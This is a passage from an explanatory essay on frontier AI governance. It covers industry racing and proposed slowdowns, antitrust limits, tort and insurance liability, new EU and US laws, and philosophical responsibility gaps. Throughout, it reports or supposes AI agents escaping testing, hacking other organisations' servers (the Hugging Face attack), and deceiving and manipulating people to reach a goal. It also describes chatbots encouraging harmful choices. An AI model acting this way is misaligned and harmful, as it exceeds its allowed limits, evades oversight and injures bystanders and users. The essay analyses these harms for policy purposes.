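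Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other companies near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in the second situation would sincerely say this, but one in the first might say it too, so we can't tell from the statement which situation the industry is in.

Amodei believes that competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in it. He acknowledges that the effect is strongest for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. To change the result in the first table, a reputation for caution would have to be worth more than $15 billion. That is plausible for a cheap practice,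 such as publishing a report, but much less so for a long delay.

The table includes only the developers' own money. Most of the damage from a serious accident might fall on other people, so two companies could both be content to race when everyone else would want them to stop.

### Slowing down together

In July, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies were close to automating AI research and moving faster than anyone could handle. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,290 had signed by the end of the month, according to thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 1*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,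 had not.

According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the most common criticism was that the signatories were asking the government to do something they could do themselves. An engineer who objects to the work can resign, but the table shows why a person might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still doubt that stopping alone would help. On 4 September, the sponsors of the three state laws on frontier AI also called on the developers to work together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

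Amodei set out a plan eight days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had concluded that AI was improving much faster because it had begun to help build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over computers across the whole internet. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks an extra year or two would be very useful now.

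His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

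Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI soon did the same. In the example, evaluators would provide the reliable information that two worried companies need, while agreed limits might change the outcome for companies that are not worried enough.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised better internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to thezvi, its main practical effect was to give the companies a go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards.

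### Objections and antitrust law

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. A general slowdown might be unnecessary if every company recognised the danger of its own models in time and accepted the loss from holding them back. However, OpenAI did not recognise the danger in May or June.

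Trump objects that China might catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is the same problem as that of North and South, but between countries instead of companies. Amodei replies that America can protect its lead by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which would give it time to take more care. How much time depends on how large the lead is and how well the controls work.

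Some critics distrust the people proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on progress could protect whoever is ahead. OpenAI accepted in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace.

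An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of America's Sherman Antitrust Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by a rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause a hard case. Rivals would be agreeing to hold back a product, which the law is ordinarily meant to prevent, and it is difficult to defend an agreement on public safety grounds under a test about competition.

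Less drastic cooperation carries less risk, but companies may avoid even that if they are unsure of the law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the danger, and that antitrust policy could allow them without giving up its main principles. The Accord gives companies some political cover, but it does not amend the Sherman Act, and private parties can bring antitrust claims as well as the government.

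### What companies have done since October

The promise of outside evaluators has progressed the most. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

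Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so a harsh reviewer risks not being invited back.

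OpenAI moved more slowly. By early December it had announced what thezvi's *AI #197* calls "at least some form" of embedded evaluators. It also published figures on how its models' perplexity had changed over time, and suggested that companies use such figures to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The figures cover pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text, so a company could keep them steady and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

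There is little sign of a general slowdown yet. On 5 November, METR published the results of a separate inquiry, for which Anthropic had shared internal data and allowed staff interviews. METR found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's threshold for automated research also refers to a doubling, but it uses an older baseline and applies only if automation is a plausible cause. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

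Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on how the company measures up to its policy. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other companies how to speed up. He may be right, but the public then has to take Anthropic's and METR's word for one of the most important facts in the debate.

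On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. This is the clearest case this year of a developer slowing down before something went wrong, and no written commitment required it. Freedom Bunker reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that it has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. InfoCom adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow.

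Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to regulate the pace. One of his proposals would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so it is not surprising that Anthropic asks less of itself than it would accept under a law that bound everyone.

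## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Congress has not passed the law that Amodei wants, but people injured by an AI system can already turn to tort law, which lets victims claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. Judges in the United States and Britain have made most of this law by deciding cases. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that it already applies to frontier developers, because everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger. They prefer regulation to lawsuits, but they think lawsuits can fill some of the gap until regulation arrives.

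### Three claims against a developer

Suppose an AI agent escapes onto the internet during testing and wipes the servers of a freight company that has never dealt with the agent's developer. The company spends $3 million on repairs and loses $10 million of business. It could try to sue for negligence, for a defective product, or under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

To win a negligence claim, the freight company must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury for which courts award compensation. It must show that each of these is more likely than not. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) says that defendants seldom dispute the duty, because most courts now define it broadly. The argument is usually about how careful the developer was. To decide what a reasonable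 developer would have done, a court would look at safety laws, industry standards and expert opinion. If the developer had monitoring available and left it off, the freight company would have a strong case.

The developer might argue that its carelessness did not cause the damage because better monitoring would not have stopped the agent. It might also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Choi finds the second argument weak because the developer only needs to have foreseen the general kind of harm, and a company that tests an agent's hacking skills can foresee hacking.

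Courts usually award compensation for injury to people or damage to property, and for the financial losses that follow from it. They often reject claims for lost profits alone. If wiping the servers counts as property damage, the freight company may recover both the $3 million and the $10 million. But if the agent had disabled another firm's booking website, and the freight company had only lost customers as a result, it might recover nothing.

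To win a product liability claim, the freight company would have to show that the developer supplied a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault, or inadequate warnings. In many American states, someone who complains of a bad design must show that a safer one was feasible, which makes the claim much like one for negligence. The freight company would also have trouble showing that the agent was a product. American courts have mostly said that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and the developer had not sold this agent to anyone.

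The third claim comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 House of Lords case about a flooded coal mine. The judges held that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land must pay if it escapes and does damage, however careful they were. English courts have since limited the rule to damage to a neighbour's land, so it would probably not help a freight company whose servers were wiped. American courts developed it into a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals.

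Under the American rule, the freight company would not have to prove carelessness. It would have to persuade the court that testing such agents is abnormally dangerous, and that the damage resulted from the kind of danger that makes it abnormal. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. The freight company's case is stronger because only a few firms build frontier models and the risks may be very large. The developer benefits from the technology's value and from judges' reluctance to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous.

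Judges also tend not to apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. Strict liability is therefore better suited to an escape from a test, and product liability to harm from a released model. In July, Hugging Face was in much the same position as the freight company, but it decided not to sue, so the courts lost an early chance to decide which claims would succeed.

### What is a precaution worth?

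In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care. Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. That expected harm is the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose better isolation of test systems would cost a developer $50 million and lower the chance of a $2 billion loss from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is 5 per cent of $2 billion, or $100 million. Since that is twice the cost, the developer is negligent under Hand's formula if it does nothing. If the isolation cost $150 million, the developer would not be negligent under Hand's formula, but it might still be at fault under Britain's *Edwards* test, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

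Courts rarely have such figures. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they mostly compare a defendant's conduct with the best practices of its industry. Following industry practice helps a defendant, but it is not a complete defence because a jury can decide that the whole industry is careless.

Even with the isolation, there is still a 1 per cent chance of the $2 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $20 million. If the accident happens, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence law and the victims bear the loss, whereas under strict liability the developer pays for it.

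The difference can determine whether a project goes ahead. If the developer expects a profit of $10 million after paying for the isolation, it will proceed under negligence law, even though the project exposes other people to $20 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $10 million, so it would drop the project unless customers were willing to pay more for the result.

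### Should a careful developer pay?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping pet tigers, and argues that developers should be liable for the harm it causes even if they took reasonable care. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had done the standard tests, but probably not whether anyone should have trained or released a model that its makers did not fully understand.

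Anthropic argued in 2024 that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its precautions fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so best practice may not be good enough. A developer that must pay even if it followed best practice has a reason to look for better precautions, and to delay a model if it finds none. The developer also knows more about its model than a regulator or a jury does, so Weil would rather have the developer weigh the danger, with its own money at stake.

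He responds to the complaint that this would slow innovation by arguing that expected liability would hold a project back only when its expected harm came close to its benefits, and that society should want more caution in those cases. This assumes the developer can capture enough of the benefits through its prices. If a model leads to a medical discovery that other companies use for free, its developer would pay for all the harm but earn only part of the gain, so strict liability could stop some worthwhile projects.

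Choi prefers negligence because it directs attention to the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He worries that treating a model like a wild animal lets engineers distance themselves from what they have built. He also questions the assumption that developers know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. If they don't, strict liability only penalizes building AI, although he accepts that someone who thinks AI is not ready for the public might want that. He adds that American courts have retreated from strict liability, partly because they find negligence fairer.

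However, negligence needs a standard of care, and software engineers have disagreed for decades about what counts as reasonable practice. Choi proposes borrowing the rule for doctors and lawyers, whom courts judge by the customs of their profession. A developer could follow any established school of thought, but would be liable if it departed from all of them or did something obviously unacceptable. Experts would have to explain in court what the industry actually does, which would make its practices public.

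That rule is lenient on an industry whose customary practices are poor. In September 2026 several frontier developers were still working out how to keep agents inside their test environments, so an expert could truthfully have said that imperfect containment was normal. HSE would reject that excuse, and a jury applying the ordinary standard of reasonable care could reject it too.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include large software firms, wants laws to distinguish companies that develop AI systems from those that deploy them, because developers often cannot see or control how customers use their systems. A bank that uses a general-purpose model to reject loan applications chooses the purpose, the data and the amount of human review. Making the developer pay for every bad decision would give the bank less reason to be careful.

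The objection has little force when an agent escapes from its developer's own test, since there is no deployer. It is stronger for a hospital's chatbot, where both the developer and the deployer could have prevented the harm. A court can divide the damages between them, but it must judge how much each contributed, and comparing their conduct raises many of the questions about fault that strict liability was meant to avoid. Strict liability seems easiest to defend when an agent attacks bystanders' computers on its own, and negligence seems easiest to defend when the harm depends heavily on what a customer did.

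### The chatbot lawsuits

Most of the people now suing AI companies over injuries are users or their families. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.ai after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company's app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, and Sewell had become attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia also sued Google, which had hired Character.ai's founders. Her claims include negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat*.

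In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. This was an early sign that the traditional view of software might not protect chatbot companies. But early in 2026 Character.ai and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, as the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026) recounts, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death. Most viable tort claims settle, which spares families years of litigation but gives other developers no ruling to follow.

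OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. It was the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT, according to Cebu Daily News' *OpenAI sued over California teen’s death*. OpenAI pointed to its safeguards but acknowledged that they can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission could help later claimants show that the company foresaw the danger. IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* describes similar allegations made later that year by the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan.

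Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services in the United States broad immunity for what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubt that this immunity covers chatbots, since the company's own system writes the replies.

Causation may be harder for the families to prove than a lack of care, as the case of Bowen Wan suggests. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco County Superior Court on 27 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT planned how she could stop taking her epilepsy medicine within about 25 days, advised her to hide this from her doctors, and dismissed her symptoms as she came off it. Rosenbluth, in *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions.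 It cost her everything*, reports that doctors considered the reduction unsafe and said it could trigger seizures.

According to the complaint, the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. As IBTimes UK points out, neither that finding nor the low level of the drug in her blood establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible. OpenAI could argue that she already wanted to stop the medicine because she feared it was hurting her in job interviews, and that people with severe epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medicine. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that she raised concerns about the plan at least 158 times. Her parents can point to these doubts, which suggest that a firm warning might have changed her mind.

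They also allege that OpenAI enforced its limits on copying protected text more strictly than its limits on medical advice. If they can prove this, it would help show that a workable precaution existed. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT should not replace professional care. It added that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

### When the company cannot pay

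A family that wins in court still has to collect the money. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.ai's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case number 26-11603) and wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer on those terms does not take on the old lawsuits, so people with unsettled claims must look mainly to the money from the sale, which they share with the company's other creditors.

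Character.ai may not have much money to pay claims for harm. Smirks and Pangs won the auction for its app with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney offered another $20 million, mainly for a licence to use the technology. Both sales needed a judge's approval, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the dates of the hearing. Character.ai put both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

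Besides facing lawsuits, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Still, the case shows how quickly the value of an AI company can move out of its victims' reach. Of its 86 employees, 66 had already gone to Disney, which expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* on the Swedish business site Realtid. That is nine times what Disney offered the company itself. Officials from 41 states complained that the hiring had made it harder for other bidders to compete. The judge let the sale process continue but postponed a decision on the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

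The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens a company's incentive to be careful. If the developer considering the $50 million isolation system is worth only $500 million, it can lose no more than that in the $2 billion accident. Without the system, it has a 6 per cent chance of losing that amount, which is an expected loss of $30 million. Its owners therefore have no financial reason to spend $50 million on the system, even though it would prevent $100 million of expected harm.

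Under negligence law, the developer would have to be worth more than about $830 million before the isolation paid for itself. Under strict liability the figure is almost $1 billion, because a developer that installs the system saves less: it must still pay if the harm occurs, and a 1 per cent chance of that remains. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. Neither strict liability nor a larger award of damages solves the problem.

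### Charging for near misses

No company could pay for the worst accidents that AI developers themselves warn about, and some of those accidents might leave no working courts. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for these risks earlier. When a smaller accident reveals such a risk, the court would order the developer to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

Weil imagines a drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Those people can sue for their injuries. But the accident also reveals that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. Weil calls such an accident a warning shot, and would make the company pay for the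 larger risk as well.

The size of the award depends on how many warning shots come before each catastrophe. In its simplest form, the calculation is

D = H ÷ N

where D is the punitive damages in each case, H is the harm from the catastrophe, and N is the expected number of warning shots for each catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and there are 1,000 warning shots for each one. A court would add $10 billion to the compensation in each case. Over many cases, developers would then pay for the whole expected loss, although no court ever ruled on the catastrophe itself.

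This works only if the company and its insurers can pay D. If they can raise $20 billion between them, they can pay an award of $10 billion. But if there were only 10 warning shots for each catastrophe, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the company would again be judgment-proof. Weil accepts this limit. If warning shots turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must.

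American courts might not accept such awards. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If compensation for the trial volunteers' injuries came to $5 million, Weil's $10 billion would be 2,000 times that amount. A court would also have to estimate H and N, and nobody has reliable figures for either. If N were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the award would fall from $10 billion to $100 million.

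Very large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal depends on someone else being able to find them. And it needs a victim who is willing to sue. The attack on Hugging Face looks much like a warning shot, but a court could award punitive damages for it only if Hugging Face sued.

### Can insurers make developers safer?

Another remedy for judgment-proof companies is to make them buy insurance. If the $500 million developer had to insure against the full $2 billion loss under strict liability, a premium that matched the risk would be $120 million without the isolation system and $20 million with it. The developer would then install the system, because it costs $50 million and would save $100 million in premiums.

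Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting customers, setting conditions or charging careless ones more. Trout finds that these measures outweigh moral hazard only if something already makes companies less careful than they should be and the insurer has good reason to correct it.

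Insurers try hardest to prevent harm when they have a lot to lose on a few large policies. Specialists do better than general insurers, and mutuals, which their customers own, tend to do better still. An insurer with few competitors also gains more from safety research, because rivals can't offer lower prices to the customers it has made safer. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent leaks has sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them safer. American Nuclear Insurers, which insures nuclear power stations, employs nuclear engineers, inspects its customers' plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what the engineers find.

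Frontier AI meets the first requirement. Trout argues that developers neglect rare disasters because they are racing for customers, rivals benefit from any safety research they share, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main problem. He took $20 billion as roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, and judged that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a loss of that size themselves. He was less sure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might go bankrupt, but his figures date from 2025 and both companies have grown a great deal since.

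The insurance industry does not yet meet the second requirement. Existing policies probably cover most small harms from AI, but they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount. He expects that hardly any would offer much more than $500 million.

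Trout therefore proposes that governments require only the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurance company they own. They could jointly set up a mutual, and if they failed to, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly. Trout warns against a broader rule requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover each, because insurers would compete on price, wait to learn the risks from claims, and do little to prevent a disaster.

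His argument also bears on the dispute between Weil and Choi. Under negligence law, a company that meets the industry's standards usually owes nothing, so an insurer that covers the whole industry saves money by keeping those standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer can save money only by preventing harm.

The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, because insurers have had so much trouble making that distinction in cyber insurance. Trout accepts that this is hard but says insurers can still require particular safeguards and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. However, an AI insurer would face a new model every few months, while nuclear engineers can inspect the same reactor for decades. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund his paper but would gain if governments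 followed the paper's advice. He makes a good case that insurance could help under the right rules, but no country has tried those rules on AI.

### New laws in Europe and America

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, courts can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. These provisions would help a family in the position of Bowen Wan's parents.

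They would not help the freight company. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property or data used purely for business. Someone could claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. The directive would have made fault and causation easier to prove in negligence claims over AI, including claims by businesses. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That left businesses harmed by AI to rely on the differing laws of 27 countries.

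The attack on Hugging Face prompted US senators to act. Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing on 30 September that AI agents are products and that their makers should be held responsible for them. His principle was "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

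Under the bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Anyone who knowingly operates an agent that recklessly causes damage would also be liable. Both rules depend on fault, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable for an attack that got past them. A company that tests its agents' hacking abilities, as OpenAI did in July, could hardly deny knowing about them, so a trial would probably depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Murphy wants the heads of careless companies to face prison, a threat that would still matter to them if the company had no money left.

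Other senators have discussed a duty of care that the government would enforce. In September, negotiators including John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the measure would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. Tort law is mostly state law, so victims could lose their claims against developers if Congress worded that provision broadly.

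On 7 October a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The bill would probably need the signature of President Trump, who said in September that the government already had the powers it needed.

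## Where does accountability for powerful AI break down?

Compensation, fines and prison sentences all require someone who is responsible for the harm. Some philosophers argue that there may be no such person when an AI system learns its own behaviour. Their critics reply that someone usually is responsible, and that holding them accountable is the harder problem. The incidents of 2026 mostly support the critics.

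### Machines that nobody controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could expect that.

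Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement because they pick up new behaviour in use that their makers cannot foresee. A neural network stores what it has learned across a mass of numerical weights, so an engineer cannot read it or check it for mistakes. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and a software agent may make them where its maker cannot see. Neither the manufacturer nor the user then has enough control over a particular action to deserve blame for it. Matthias also thinks that society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Society will therefore keep suffering harm for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

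One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Another is a robot pet that learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a small child.

This description fits frontier models only in part. Their developers cannot predict everything a model will do from its parameters, and agents work out of sight. But a developer normally fixes the parameters before release, so it can test the same version its customers will use.

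Matthias also infers too quickly that someone who cannot control a particular action is not responsible for it. A lift company cannot know which passengers its system will strand, but it can measure how often the system strands people and decide whether that is good enough to sell. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that an error won't happen, but a duty to manage risk does not require that guarantee. He concedes in a footnote that the company might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers. That kind of responsibility covers much of what people want from AI developers.

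### Is there really a gap?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. Suppose a government agency uses an AI system to decide who receives disability benefits, and the system wrongly rejects thousands of people.

- There is a culpability gap if nobody involved deserves blame for the errors. This is the gap Matthias had in mind.
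- There is a moral accountability gap if the people who built and used the system cannot understand or explain to others what they did through it.
- There is a public accountability gap if citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who made the decision.
- There is an active responsibility gap if the designers and officials never recognised, before anything went wrong, that preventing such errors was their job.

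The gaps can have different causes. An opaque model may prevent an explanation, but so may a contract that lets the supplier keep its methods secret, and better engineering would not fix the contract. The active responsibility gap is the closest to the duty to manage risk. It describes OpenAI fairly well in early July, when the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand what one of the company's teams had noticed in May.

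Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI leaves a gap in responsibility. He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as judging their character, asking for their reasons and imposing a penalty. If one of these makes no sense, others may still be appropriate. For example, people can ask an engineer to explain and correct a failure even if nobody deserves punishment. Tigard thinks these practices can extend to AI systems themselves to some degree. Applying them to an AI system does less for a victim, because correcting a model does not compensate anyone.

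Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) reply more simply in *The risks of autonomous machines* that either the harm was blameless, as some accidents are, or somebody deserves indirect blame for designing, selling or approving a machine that was too dangerous. Either way, someone bears whatever blame there is. They think the important question is whether the machine's level of risk was acceptable.

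Their reply works well for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have predicted which agent would find which flaw, but it chose to run hundreds of capable agents with its monitoring turned off. The reply works less well when a system hurts someone even though everyone built and tested it carefully. The injured person may not be satisfied to learn that nobody was to blame. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, leaving society to bear the cost. Taxpayers who fund a space programme can reasonably accept that, but a bystander to an AI test has not agreed to any such arrangement. This is one reason some lawyers want developers to pay without proof of fault.

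### Many hands and the nearest human

Even when people are to blame, they may be hard to identify. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied a concept from political science, the problem of many hands, to computing. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive, sometimes fatal overdoses in the 1980s. Many people had contributed, so each could blame someone else. The software had errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware that would have caught them, and the operators saw error messages that explained almost nothing.

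Nissenbaum argued that organisations had let responsibility become obscure, partly by treating software bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. She recommended clearer standards of care and strict liability for some software.

The problem is larger when lawmakers want to punish individuals, as Senator Murphy does, than when the question is whether a company as a whole should be held accountable. OpenAI can apologise or pay without first establishing which employee should have connected the warnings of May and June. But if individuals are to be punished, the team that saw the first message board, the on-call staff who let a similar test continue in June and the leaders who did not know about either could each say that someone else had the missing information.

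When investigators do blame an individual, they may blame the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person's reputation takes the damage and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of these accidents stressed the operators' mistakes more than the confusing systems they were using.

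In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators criticised both the driver, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some responsibility, but Uber had designed a job in which she watched a car that rarely required her to intervene.

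Elish studied a handful of well-known accidents, so her work cannot show how often this happens. It is still a useful warning for AI companies that promise human oversight. The on-call responders who advised on 27 June that OpenAI's test could continue would be easy to blame, although they may not have known what another team had seen in May.

### Responsible, but to whom?

Accountability can break down even when everyone knows who is responsible. The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these parts is missing, there is an accountability gap. A company that publishes a frank report has explained itself, but it is not fully accountable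 if nobody can question the report or penalise the company.

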